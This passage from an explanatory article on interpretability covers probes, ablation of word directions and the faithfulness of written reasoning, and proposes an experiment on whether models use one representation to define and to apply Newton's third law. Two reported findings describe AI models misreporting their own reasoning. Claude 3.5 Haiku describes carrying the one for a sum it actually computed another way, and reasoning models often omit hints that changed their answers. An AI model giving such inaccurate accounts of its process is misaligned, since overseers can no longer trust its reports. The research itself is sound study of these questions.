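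A model can therefore use information in one task through a route that it doesn't need for another. This could explain why a model can define a concept but fail to use it, even if it doesn't hold two conflicting ideas of that concept. For example, it might describe a rhyme scheme through one route and write verse mostly through another. However, the experiment was about languages, and nobody has shown that the same division explains the failures that Mancoridis and colleagues found.

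The researchers also removed the ten strongest of these directions at each token. Questions that needed an unspoken intermediate step became almost impossible for Sonnet 4.5, but its score on MMLU's multiple-choice questions hardly changed. This supports a suspicion behind all the tests described here, that a model can do well on such an exam without the processing needed to use a concept flexibly. The model may still have represented concepts when it answered, because these directions account for less than a tenth of the variation in its states.

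The same research shows that a probe's success can mislead, because most of what the probe reads may have little effect on the answer. For unspoken steps such as "China", the researchers built a probe and split its direction into two parts. The part made of word directions, 10% to 15% of the whole, changed the answer in 61% of trials. The rest did so in 28%, and in only 6% when the researchers held the word directions fixed.

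### What written reasoning adds

A model's written reasoning is easier to inspect than its internal states, but it may not describe how the model reached the answer. Nwadike and colleagues propose judging written steps by validity, whether each step is sound, and by faithfulness, whether the steps reflect the process that produced the answer. (Some researchers use the same two words for the success of a model's own edits to a question.) A derivation of the third law could be valid and still have no influence on the answer letter the model then chooses.

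Their argument for written reasoning is that each token passes through a fixed number of layers, so a model can't carry out an arbitrarily long calculation without writing anything down. If it writes down each result and reads it back, it can continue for as long as necessary. On hard problems, then, the model must rely on at least some of what it writes.

Anthropic's removal experiment supports this. With the ten strongest word directions removed, Sonnet 4.5 did much worse on school mathematics problems when it had to answer immediately than when it could write out the steps. The written steps seem to have held intermediate results that the model would otherwise have had to keep in its internal states.

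Easy problems need no such help. Opus 4.5 solved (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 in one pass, and researchers saw 21, 42 and 49 appear in its internal states in that order. If a model can answer the truck question that way, any explanation it writes could come after it has already worked out the answer. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* gives a clear example of a false explanation. Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 by estimating the total along one pathway and working out the last digit along another. When asked how it had done the sum, it described the standard method of carrying the one.

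A model's written reasoning can also leave out what decided its answer. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) tested this by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time. Newer models have since replaced both and may have different rates.

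A tester can check whether the written reasoning affects the answer by changing it. In the truck question, the tester replaces a correct step with "the truck pushes three times as hard" and has the model continue. If the model now chooses B, the answer depends on the written step. If it still chooses C without remarking on the contradiction, the step probably didn't affect the answer. This test works only when the tester can edit the model's reasoning, and some companies show users only a summary of it.

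### An experiment that could separate the possibilities

A researcher could combine a probe with a swap to test whether defining and using the third law rely on one representation. None of the studies above uses both methods for definition and use. The invented law from earlier, under which each body pushes with a force proportional to its own mass, is a useful contrast to the real one.

The researcher first asks the model to define or explain the two laws, and trains a probe to tell from the model's states which law is in force. The researcher then tests whether the probe can do the same while the model answers questions about crashes. The prompts for these questions should convey the law only through examples, such as two balls pushing apart, so that the probe can't rely on words from the definitions. A probe trained on random labels serves as a control.

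Next, the researcher gives the model crash questions under the real law and shifts its state towards the invented law, using only the difference found in the definition questions. The answers should then follow the invented law in detail.

| Which experiences the larger force? | Before the change | If the change replaces the law | If it only makes the model avoid "the same" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A truck and a lighter car | Both the same | The car | The truck or the car |
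| Two cars of equal mass | Both the same | Both the same | One of the cars |
| A car and a bicycle | Both the same | The bicycle | The car or the bicycle |

The question about two equal cars matters most, because its answer should stay the same while the answers to the other two change. Random changes of the same size shouldn't produce this pattern. If the probe works on crash questions and the answers follow the invented law, the model probably uses one representation for both tasks. If the probe works but the answers don't change, the model contains the information but may not use it to answer. If only a probe trained on crash questions works on them, the model more likely has separate routines for the two tasks.

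If no probe works, the model may rely on stored associations, or it may represent the law in a way that a linear probe can't detect. The swap can put the model in a state that no ordinary question would produce, so it shows what can control the answer, but not necessarily what usually does.

Even a clear result would apply to only one law in one model. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) points out that most successful explanations of models' internals come from narrow tasks with fixed inputs, and the truck question is such a task. The experiment also requires access to the model's states, which developers of the strongest models rarely give to outsiders, so most testers of those models can examine only the answers.
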